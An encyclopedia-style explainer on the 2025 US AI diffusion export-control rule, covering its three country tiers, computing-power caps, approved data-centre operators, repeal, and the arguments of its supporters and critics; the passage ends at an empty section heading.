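# Sorting countries into tiers to govern AI computing power: the debate

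## The chips, the three tiers and the caps

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States issued a regulation that sorted every country into one of three groups and limited how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) most of them could buy. Its formal title was "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but most people call it the AI diffusion rule. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and repealed most of it in November 2026, so no exporter ever had to comply with the limits. People still disagree about who should be able to buy AI computing power in bulk, on what conditions, and whether one government should decide.

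### Why a government can control chips

Companies train and run the most capable AI models on specialised processors, usually called GPUs (graphics processing units), which they install in data centres by the tens of thousands. Governments find these chips easier to control than most of what an AI developer needs, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. By contrast, anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it, and research ideas spread through papers and the people who know them. Chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. The Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison when BIS wrote the rule, draws 700 watts according to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference table of chip specifications. Fifty thousand of them would draw 35 megawatts, excluding cooling.

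Very few firms can supply such chips. Nvidia designs the H100 but has it made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that is the world's leading contract chipmaker, or foundry (Choquette 2022, *NVIDIA Hopper GPU*). Nvidia's main rival, AMD, also depends on TSMC for its AI chips. Washington can therefore reach most of the world's supply through a handful of American designers and one foundry. It binds the foundry through a separate rule on foreign goods made with US technology. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a companion measure that requires foundries such as TSMC to check the designers who place orders with them.

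Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that Chinese factories were getting low yields of advanced chips and that China could not meet its own demand, let alone export. But he said that American and allied dominance depended on current conditions and might not last, and he warned that any forecast of Chinese capacity was very uncertain.

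### Licences and country groups

An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. The exporter applies to BIS and describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS approves or refuses after consulting other departments. A licence can also be required for a resale from one foreign country to another, or for a transfer between two firms in the same foreign country. For each kind of case, BIS publishes a default answer, either a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial", which it follows unless it finds a reason not to. A licence exception lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying.

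American export law sorted countries into lettered and numbered groups long before AI became a concern. Country Group D:5, for example, lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The chip controls grew out of this system. *Export Controls* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists one main rule in 2022 and two more in 2023. The 2022 rule targeted China. In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to several other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), partly because officials feared that Chinese institutions were renting chips in foreign data centres or buying them through shell companies.

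CSIS called the diffusion rule an unprecedented global export control regime. That description fits the rule's reach, but ranking countries was not new. BIS added a licence requirement for every destination, which Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) identifies as new, and a cap on the quantity each country could receive. Before the rule, an exporter could send H100s to Poland or Brazil without a licence.

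Experience in the Gulf led officials towards a general formula. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes how the UAE got its chips under the 2023 rules. After months of negotiation, the Emirati technology company G42 sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, and Washington then granted licences. Both governments got something they wanted, but the slow process frustrated most of the parties, and officials doubted that they could repeat it country by country.

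### Counting computing power

BIS measures the caps in total processing performance (TPP) instead of number of chips, because a new chip may do the work of several old ones. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels that out. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800 at either length (989 × 16 = 15,824 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832).

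The worldwide licence requirement applied to any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the threshold was lower for chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold.

The country cap was 790 million TPP. At 15,824 TPP each, that is about 49,900 H100s, the source of the commonly quoted figure of 50,000 chips. A country using AMD's faster MI300X, at about 20,900 TPP each, would have reached the cap after about 37,800 chips. TPP measures arithmetic but not memory, which matters a good deal for running large models. Nvidia's H200 therefore uses up no more of the cap than the H100, because it has the same computing core, even though it has more and faster memory.

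The main quantities in the rule convert as follows.

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | up to 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

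### The three tiers

"Tier" is common shorthand for the rule's groups. The rule's text instead uses lists of eligible destinations and refers to the older country groups. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces that text in an archive of AI laws.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The White House promised these partners "no restrictions" on chip sales in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the rule. That was nearly right, since exporters needed no licence and faced no quantity limit. But each buyer had to sign a one-time certificate agreeing, among other things, not to pass the chips to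 anyone outside tier 1 without permission from BIS.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), lists Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela in this tier. BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, so little changed for these countries.

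All other countries were in tier 2, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states. BIS would presume approval for each country until its licences for that country added up to 790 million TPP, and after that it would refuse. The cap covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole and excluded chips that had arrived before 2025. A tier 2 government could up to double its cap through government-to-government assurances, which the White House described as aligning the country's export control, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

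A buyer's treatment depended on where its company was headquartered as well as where the chips were located. A Chinese company's data centre in Germany was treated as tier 3, and the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the tier 1 exception. Without this test, a buyer could have escaped its tier by opening an office abroad.

Small purchases were exempt from the caps. A buyer anywhere except tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this size, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Its fact sheet described the exemption as covering "orders" up to that size, but under the rule the limit was a yearly total, which BIS counted per ultimate parent company. A firm therefore could not get more by splitting an order or buying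 through several subsidiaries.

### Approved data centre operators

The caps mainly bound companies that BIS had not vetted. A data centre operator that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user, with advance approval to receive them without a licence for each shipment. BIS confirmed in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a question-and-answer page for exporters, that chips sent to validated end users would not count against the host country's cap.

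Companies with headquarters in tier 1 could apply for universal status, which opened every tier 1 and tier 2 country to them under a single approval. This was the route for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It had no absolute limit on quantity, only ratios:

- no more than 7% of the company's total AI computing power in any one tier 2 country;
- no more than 25% in all countries outside tier 1 together;
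- for companies with headquarters in the United States, at least half on US soil.

An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in tier 2, with at most 70,000 in any one country there, such as Malaysia, and the rest in places like Japan or Norway. A French or Japanese operator faced the same 7% and 25% limits but did not have to keep any chips in the United States. The White House expected the 7% allowance to amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". A company would need about 2.9 million chips for 7% of its stock to reach even 200,000.

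National status was open to companies from any country outside tier 3, and it covered one country at a time. The quantity allowed per company rose each quarter, from about 40,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. By the end, a single approved company could hold more than six times the basic cap of the country it operated in. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that BIS set the amounts one generation behind what it judged necessary to train the most advanced models.

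In return, an operator had to meet the security standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor certify this every year. It also had to remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, report its stock of chips twice a year and open its records and sites to BIS. Applicants for national status also had to list their customers and show that they could prove the chips were still in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. No operator, universal or national, could train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations in a tier 2 country without permission. BIS also required licences to export the weights (the learned parameters) of closed models above this threshold, which was to rise as freely downloadable models improved.

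The text was unclear about whether national status required an arrangement between governments. In one place BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting the status. In another it made an arrangement between that government and Washington a condition for any company from tier 2. If the second passage governed, an operator in a country without such an arrangement could not have qualified, however good its security was.

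### From rule to repeal

- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, with compliance due from 15 May.
- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it.
- 13 March 2026: the department withdraws a draft replacement.
- 19 November 2026: BIS repeals most of the rule and adds licence requirements for five named countries.

The May announcement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), came two days before exporters had to comply with the rule. It did not change the law. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the rule's text was still in the regulations, and it stayed there for another 18 months. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters on the draft that the department withdrew in March, and Morrison Foerster's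 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the repeal.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

A month before BIS issued the rule, Winter-Levy published an account of the American debate based on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials in the United States, the Gulf and India. He found three strategies, though he called the groupings crude. Many people hold a mixture, but the groupings are a useful guide to who disagrees with whom and about what.

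Supporters of control want the most advanced chips and models to stay within a small group of close allies. Many are national security officials and analysts who expect AI to become dramatically more powerful within a few years, so they value even a short lead. If they are right, a data centre in a half-friendly country is a strategic asset that the host could spy on or seize, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Some also argue on safety grounds that the more countries can build frontier systems, the harder it becomes for any of them to slow down and test.

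Supporters of diffusion want American technology in as many markets as possible, as soon as possible. They include chipmakers, much of the technology industry, and analysts who think AI will spread through economies over decades, as electricity did. They expect foreign customers to stay with whichever supplier arrives first, and they fear that buyers whom Washington turns away will fund the growth of a rival industry. They cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which, according to Winter-Levy, mostly drove foreign customers away from British firms.

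Supporters of leverage would sell chips in exchange for concessions. Some would ask only for measures related to AI, such as secure data centres, incident reports and registers of where chips are. Others would ask for distance from Huawei, votes at the United Nations or military basing rights. The approach depends on Washington judging correctly how badly others need its chips. Otherwise it may give away a strategic technology for too little, or ask for too much and lose the sale and perhaps the partner. Country caps, which one industry source called a "trustometer", also strain diplomatic relations because they make public how far the United States trusts each government.

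Winter-Levy placed the Biden administration closest to leverage, and the rule BIS issued a month later supports his view, though each camp could claim parts of it. The half-at-home ratio fits control, the small-order exemption fits diffusion, and the doubled caps and the conditions on approved operators are almost purely leverage. Much of the disagreement between the camps is factual, chiefly over how fast AI will advance and how soon China will have chips to sell abroad. Someone who changed their mind on either question could move from one camp to another without changing their values.

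## The case for worldwide caps and security conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasons in the preamble to the rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Biden officials defended the rule to reporters in much the same terms, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, published an analysis of its rationale the day after the announcement. A detailed defence from industry came in April 2025, after the officials responsible had left office, when Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, submitted its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to BIS. The company urged the Trump administration to keep the rule and tighten it.

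These supporters stressed different things, but their arguments add up to one case with five premises:

1. If Washington controls chip sales to China alone, every other country remains a route to China.
2. Investigating suspicious sales one by one comes too late, because the chips have already moved.
3. A limit on how many chips a country can import also limits how many can leak from it.
4. The largest clusters should be where the United States and its partners can secure them.
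5. The American lead in chips is temporary, so Washington should set its conditions while buyers have no good alternative.

All of this assumes that access to chips largely determines who can have powerful AI, so that assumption comes first.

### Why large numbers of chips matter

BIS's argument started from the risk of misuse. US agencies expected more capable models to help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and to support cyberattacks, military planning and mass surveillance. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but such safeguards are much easier to remove for anyone who has the model's weights. A hostile group could steal a frontier model's weights or train its own model, which takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. BIS therefore wanted to control both the weights and large clusters of advanced chips.

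In its earlier chip controls, from 2022 and 2023, BIS restricted even small shipments to China and other countries of concern, because a military or intelligence service could make use of a few chips. In the rest of the world, BIS worried about quantities large enough to train a frontier model, so it could consistently exempt small buyers from the caps. "The focus is on the frontier," Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters, according to *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security* (Stoddart, 2025).

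Some supporters cared as much about running models as about training them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* that computing power was a bottleneck for every major AI company, both in developing models and in deploying them across an economy. On this view, a cluster of 50,000 chips matters even if nobody trains a frontier model on it. This is a stronger argument for limiting totals than the one BIS gave.

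Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, called computing power a "strategic leverage point". He read the rule as an attempt to keep the United States and its partners in the lead, manage security risks, and let useful AI spread, three goals that seem to compete. Chips suited these goals because Washington could release them in stages and attach conditions to each release.

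### From controls on China to limits everywhere

In 2023, before the diffusion rule, BIS began requiring a US licence for sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. If a Chinese firm openly bought H100s through a subsidiary in Brazil, the exporter had to apply for a licence. But ordinary Brazilian buyers needed no licence, so a subsidiary that hid its ownership could buy the chips without giving the exporter any reason to apply. BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries this way in a range of uncontrolled countries. Anthropic wrote that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies and exploiting American agencies' thin staffing and poor coordination.

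A licence requirement for every country closes this gap, at least on paper. The exporter has to apply to BIS before shipping each large order, whatever the buyer claims about its owners. BIS called a global requirement "the most effective way" to deal with the risks of large exports, and it also wanted to know where the chips were, who held them and for what purpose. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and a licence would normally expire after a year. Both conditions would have kept BIS's count close to the number of chips actually shipped.

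Supporters also argue that when a sale needs no licence, investigators start work only after something looks wrong, and by then the chips may be running in a Chinese data centre. Washington can fine the seller or blacklist the buyer, but neither penalty recovers the chips. BIS thought the problem was far worse for model weights, since a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. A terrorist group that obtained them once might have the model's full abilities permanently. BIS therefore set a presumption of denial for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models to buyers outside tier 1, but allowed a quota for chips.

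Licensing officers can be fooled, however, and the quota is meant to limit the damage when they are. If every buyer licensed under one country's cap turned out to be a front for a Chinese laboratory, the loss would be serious but limited to about 50,000 H100 equivalents over three years. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described this approach as a way to reduce the surplus that could leak to China, instead of policing every point in the supply chain.

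The limit was looser than it sounds, for several reasons:

- It applied country by country. More than a hundred countries were in tier 2, and a hundred full caps would come to five million H100 equivalents. The cap restricted any single route tightly and the total hardly at all.
- Small orders did not count towards it. Thirty buyers who each took the full yearly exemption would have matched their country's three-year cap in one year.
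- Chips that an owner lost, resold or moved elsewhere stopped counting. BIS may only have wanted to spare honest buyers a penalty for breakages, but on a literal reading a country that leaked chips could have imported replacements.
- Approved operators were outside it altogether, so for them BIS relied on inspections and reports.

Anthropic asked BIS to lower the small-order exemption, which it valued at about $40 million of chips per buyer. In a shorter statement, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it warned that smugglers could make repeated purchases just under the limit. Because the limit was a yearly total, a smuggler would have needed many front companies with no visible common owner. That is harder, but Anthropic said Chinese firms were already creating such companies.

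The idea of limiting a country's total computing power outlasted the diffusion rule. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) complained to the Commerce Department that the Biden administration had focused too much on particular kinds of chips and too little on countries' totals. The committee wanted to restrain China's total. The diffusion rule's caps also limited totals, but BIS had applied them to middle-tier countries.

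### Where the largest clusters should be

The case for the rule rested partly on preventing chip diversion and partly on a goal that would make sense even without smuggling. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would ensure that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries".

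BIS argued that any export of an advanced model, or of the means to make one, adds some risk of theft, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. The risk is greatest for the newest models, so BIS wanted those models and the clusters that train them to stay in low-risk places at first and spread later. It therefore set the allowances for approved national operators about 12 months behind the expected frontier. The delay would give researchers time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before other countries could reproduce it.

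People elsewhere could still use the models in the meantime, because BIS placed no new restriction on access through an ordinary application or a programming interface, where the weights stay on the developer's servers. Supporters rely on this to answer the charge that they wanted to keep AI from most of the world. A hospital in Kenya could use the best American model on the day of its release, but it could not keep a copy, and a Kenyan company could not have bought enough chips to train a rival model.

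Anthropic added an industrial reason. It noted that America's share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and that Chinese firms had come to dominate solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, both of which began as American industries. It argued that the same could happen with AI data centres, because some governments were offering companies very large sums and plentiful energy to build on their territory. It said that chips and electrical grid components were too scarce for the industry to build at full scale both at home and abroad, and that within three to five years the United States might depend on foreign data centres to run its own AI services and perhaps to train its models.

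The comparison with solar panels is imperfect, because Chinese competitors ended up owning the solar factories, whereas American companies would have owned many of the new data centres abroad. Anthropic feared dependence on the host country's power supply and goodwill, which is a real but smaller worry. Anthropic also had a stake in the outcome, since it buys computing power in a market it described as short of supply, and a rule that kept more chips in America would have favored American buyers.

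Both the security and industrial arguments weigh against a giant cluster in the Gulf, but only the industrial argument weighs against one in Norway, where a well-protected site could prevent theft but wouldn't keep the industry at home. BIS addressed security with the 25% limit on chips outside tier 1, and industry with the requirement to keep half at home. The home requirement had support in both parties. After the Trump administration dropped the rule, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for a replacement that would still encourage companies to keep most of their frontier training capacity in the United States, which they called a backstop against outsourcing America's main advantage in AI.

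### Setting terms before the lead runs out

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) identified a further aim in the rule, which was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure and used to American standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. A buyer with no second supplier will accept conditions it would refuse if Huawei could fill the same order.

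In April 2025 Anthropic thought the American position was still strong. It calculated that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 910C, did about half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and it cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects. It expected the gap to widen, because a country that could buy only chips below the control threshold would stay at that level while everyone else's chips improved, and by 2027 might pay ten times as much to train a model. The tenfold figure is plausible, since the threshold sits just below the A100, a chip from 2020, and if performance doubles every two years, it improves about elevenfold in seven years.

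That calculation applies to China and other barred countries. Tier 2 countries could buy the newest chips, but only up to a fixed total, so their share of the world's computing power would have shrunk as the world's stock grew, unless their companies won approval.

Anthropic saw the matter as urgent because it expected AI systems to have the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or 2027, and it believed that the first nation to build them would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It therefore asked the administration to keep the rule in force while revising it, since any pause would give Chinese firms time to stockpile chips. Those firms had ordered $16 billion worth of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, before Washington restricted its sale that April.

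The two arguments here depend on different facts. Rhodium described a plan to shape the market for the long term, in which data centres built to American standards, with no Chinese equipment, would probably stay that way after China caught up. The plan could succeed even if AI advanced slowly. Anthropic was concerned with a short race that might end before China caught up. If Anthropic was right about the race, it would matter much less whether buyers turned to Huawei in 2030.

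### How scarcity was supposed to win compliance

BIS designed the country caps to work together with the approval route, which gives companies a way around them. It wrote that the caps would limit diversion and also encourage companies to meet the conditions for approval.

An unapproved Brazilian company that wanted 30,000 H100s would have needed a licence, and its purchase would have used up 60% of what all unapproved buyers in Brazil could receive by licence over three years. Competitors wanting the same chips could have seen how much was left, because BIS planned to publish a running total for each country. If the company had been approved, it could have bought all 30,000 chips without using any of Brazil's cap. The Brazilian government would also have had a reason to help it qualify, because each approved company left more of the cap for the rest.

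The price of approval went well beyond locks and guards. BIS required an operator not only to give up advanced Chinese chips but also, among other things, to:

- stop depending on advanced networking equipment from companies based in China or another tier 3 country;
- remove its dependence on the telecommunications equipment and services that US regulators list as a security risk;
- cut ties with the military and intelligence bodies that American export law restricts, including joint research;
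- follow American rules on investing in sensitive Chinese technology, as if it were an American company;
- report joint ventures with tier 3 companies and all but the smallest shareholdings by them.

These conditions would have made it hard for an operator to hedge between American and Chinese suppliers, because it could not fill one hall with Nvidia chips and another with Huawei's advanced chips. Every large operator that chose American chips would have taken some business away from Chinese chipmakers in the countries where they might hope to find their first big foreign customers.

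The worldwide licence and the cap made approval much more valuable, because it offered a way past them. BIS had opened the validated end user programme to data centres in October 2024, but only for countries where buyers already needed a licence, so operators elsewhere had no reason to submit to inspections. According to Rhodium Group, BIS gained considerable leverage over data centre companies by restricting everyone first and then granting exemptions.

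The approval route also favoured companies from tier 1, because only they could get a single approval for most of the world. Heim listed this among the rule's strategic implications, since it put tier 1 providers in a position to lead. This was probably an advantage for BIS. For example, a Brazilian bank could rent capacity from an American-owned data centre in São Paulo while the chips stayed under the control of a company that the US government could easily regulate.

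Officials denied that the rule was a general tightening. According to Defense One (2025), a senior White House official said that many countries had faced long delays in getting even modest numbers of chips, "whether that's 64 chips or, you know, 2,000 chips", and that the rule would remove the licence requirement for smaller quantities. This was true for countries in the Gulf and elsewhere that had needed licences since 2023, although 2,000 H100s would have exceeded the exemption. The rule added obstacles for countries that had not needed licences before.

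Anthropic wanted the terms to be more generous in some ways and stricter in others. It suggested that tier 2 countries with strong data centre security should be able to change tier or obtain more chips, similar to the tailored partnerships that the think tank CNAS (2025) later proposed. But it wanted a country with a high smuggling risk to host more than 50,000 chips from American companies only after its government had aligned its export controls with those of the United States, acted against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stopped its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked for more money for BIS, because it thought the controls would work only if the agency could enforce them.

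### Facts and preferences in the argument

Evidence could support or undermine several of the premises. They concern whether Chinese firms obtain large numbers of chips through third countries, whether investigators can catch them in time, and how soon Chinese factories will be able to supply foreign customers, which was still a forecast in January 2025. The claim that a cap limits leakage is mostly arithmetic, and its value depends on how many chips escape through the exemptions.

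The premise about where frontier clusters should be located is largely a judgement. Evidence can show whether companies would have built their biggest data centres in the Gulf, or whether a site in Abu Dhabi is easier to rob than one in Texas, but not whether the United States and 18 partners ought to hold most of the world's frontier computing power. An Indian or Brazilian official could therefore accept every factual claim in the preamble and still object to the premise. Supporters took American national security as the standard, as export control law requires of BIS. BIS also counted benefits to other countries, and mentioned health care, education and the UN's development goals, but treated them as things to permit where security allowed.

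Using a temporary lead to set conditions involves a similar judgement. A lead that will soon disappear could equally be a reason to sell as much as possible now. The choice depends partly on how buyers would react, and partly on whether Washington values a large market share more than a smaller one under conditions it sets.

The premises also support different parts of the rule, so someone could accept some of them without accepting the whole rule. Hidden Chinese buyers and slow investigations justify requiring licences worldwide, but justifying a numerical cap also takes either the argument about limiting leakage or the argument about incentives. Neither argument justifies requiring an American company to keep half its chips at home. That requirement rests on the view that the frontier of AI belongs in the United States.

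## The case against the caps

Most critics of the rule agreed with its supporters that China should not get America's best chips. They objected to limiting how many chips everyone else could buy. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the American cloud company Oracle, wrote three long attacks on the rule in under two months. Yet in *America Last*, Glueck (2025) said American industry did not oppose greater export controls on AI chips.

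The objections began before BIS published the rule. In December 2024, CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, and four other associations wrote to the Biden administration about the rule's reported content and the rush to finish it (CCIA, 2025). Chipmakers, think tanks and European governments followed in January. They shared one central argument, but some wanted things that others would have opposed.

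### How a cap could defeat its own purpose

The argument runs in steps:

1. Companies and governments plan AI infrastructure years ahead, so they value a supplier they can rely on.
2. A cap makes them think that American supply may run out and that Washington does not fully trust them.
3. They will therefore hedge, by buying elsewhere or by building up their own industry.
4. Lost sales take research money from American firms and give it to their rivals, and Washington loses influence over the buyers.
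5. Washington can attach conditions to chips only while other countries want to buy American ones, so the caps weaken the control they were meant to strengthen.

In a February 2025 post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft president Brad Smith wrote that customers in tier 2 countries had begun to worry that they could not get enough American technology. He added that no business succeeds without its customers' confidence in future supply.

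A country can worry about its cap long before reaching it. Poland was using less than 10% of its new allowance in January 2025, according to Polish government sources cited in Brussels Signal (2025). Its deputy minister for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, still called the policy a problem in the longer term. Poland hoped to become a major centre for AI, so its government judged the cap by whether it would leave room for future data centres.

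The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) told BIS in April 2025 that the caps would have the "perverse effect" of pushing buyers towards non-US suppliers, even those with inferior technology (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, explained why inferior chips might be good enough. AI chips work in parallel, so a buyer can make up for slower chips by installing more. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video game. Adding chips works better for serving many separate users than for training one large model, where the chips must constantly exchange data. It also roughly doubles the electricity needed, going by Anthropic's comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

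The argument also depends on Huawei or another Chinese company having chips to spare, and the critics disagreed about whether one would. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, criticized much of the rule but called it incorrect that Huawei would use the rule to gain influence abroad. An essay in The Diplomat, written from the point of view of tier 2 countries, conceded that Chinese chips were worse than American ones and probably too few even for China, but predicted that this would change within a few years.

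John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) that foreign sales fund investment at home, which produces the next generation of chips and keeps the United States ahead. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* added that every sale lost to a Chinese competitor also funds that competitor's research. During a shortage, however, the caps need not reduce Nvidia's revenue, because it can sell in Texas the chips it isn't allowed to sell in Brazil. Patel and colleagues thought for a similar reason that the rule might not reduce total shipments much. Even then, the Brazilian buyer could become a Chinese chipmaker's first large foreign customer. The argument about funding rivals is therefore stronger than the argument about American revenue, provided that the rival has chips to sell.

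The Wilson Center also worried that a country that built its data centres with Chinese firms might give Beijing access to its data and leverage over it in a crisis, and would find those firms hard to replace. It compared this with mobile networks, where Huawei had taken much of the world market, partly because the United States had no equivalent product to offer. In AI the United States did have a product, and the Wilson Center thought it should sell as widely as possible while it still had one. Glueck called this strategy "flood the zone".

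### What the companies stood to lose

Nvidia had an obvious interest in opposing the rule, since it earned more from customers abroad than at home, according to Fortune (2025). It had lobbied against the rule along with Microsoft and Oracle. In a statement, its vice president Ned Finkle called the rule "drafted in secret" and said it would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He argued that BIS would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. That was misleading as a complaint about the caps, because BIS let companies ship gaming chips to tier 2 countries without a licence or even a notification, as Patel and colleagues pointed out.

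The Semiconductor Industry Association represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms elsewhere (SIA, 2025). Its president, John Neuffer, said that the government was "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" and had rushed out the rule days before a change of president without meaningful input from industry. Because chips cross several borders during manufacture, the association later said it feared that BIS would count the same silicon against several countries' caps, once as a wafer and again as a cut chip.

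The fixed caps would also have allowed fewer chips with each new generation. Patel and colleagues calculated that a country's allowance of about 50,000 H100s was equivalent to only 13,166 GB300s, an Nvidia chip due in late 2025. One cloud company could have used up that allowance by investing around $1 billion. The yearly exemption for small buyers also shrank, from 1,700 H100s to fewer than 500 GB300s.

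Oracle rents out computing power, so it worried more about where it could build data centers than about chip sales. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) argued that most chips in commercial clouds do harmless work, such as detecting bank fraud or running business software, and that the cloud company owns them and knows where they are. Sites large enough to train a frontier model, he wrote, draw so much power that "you can see them from Mars". He wanted BIS to find out who controls these sites and who their customers are, and to regulate only these sites.

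This argument is good for data centres that American companies run themselves, but weaker for chips that a local firm buys outright, because BIS was worried about local buyers who only looked honest. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is renting it. BIS had offered companies like Oracle a way round the caps through universal status, but Glueck complained that the conditions made it unattractive. He noted that the federal security standard requires data centres to be on US territory, so on his reading no foreign site complied.

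Glueck also wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%. He didn't show how he reached the figure, and it is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's view that total shipments might hardly change.

### Objections to rationing as such

Some critics objected to the caps for reasons unrelated to competition from Chinese chips. Villasenor wrote that the rule amounted to "a centrally planned global computing economy", in which officials would decide how much computing power each country needed. He added that the same chips are used to analyse large data sets and solve optimisation problems that have nothing to do with AI, so a cap would hold back much more than model training.

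The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told BIS that AI developers need worldwide use of their models, both for data on how people use them and for revenue to recover their investments. The caps could have reduced that revenue if a shortage of local computing power had made services slower or more expensive. The argument about data is weaker, because people everywhere could still have used American models through ordinary applications.

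Glueck's free-market objection was that the 7% limit let an approved company place more chips in a tier 2 country whenever it installed more anywhere else. A company that added 100,000 chips in Virginia to run video games could have sent another 7,000 to Malaysia, even though the danger in Malaysia had not changed. "If you increase the number of apples used in the U.S.," he wrote, "you increase the number of oranges available for export." This is right as a criticism of a security measure, but BIS also wanted to keep most frontier computing power in the United States and close partner countries, and a ratio does serve that purpose.

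An approved company that wanted to use its whole 25% limit for tier 2 countries had to spread it over at least four of them, because each country had a 7% limit. It could have placed 1% in each of 25 countries, and without the 7% limit it could have put all 25% in one. Glueck and Villasenor both mistook the minimum number of countries for the number a company would serve. They divided 25 by 7, got about 3.6, and concluded that a company would serve only three or four. Companies might still have preferred a few large markets such as India and Brazil, as Villasenor expected, but their reasons would have been commercial.

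### Governments that wanted to be in tier 1

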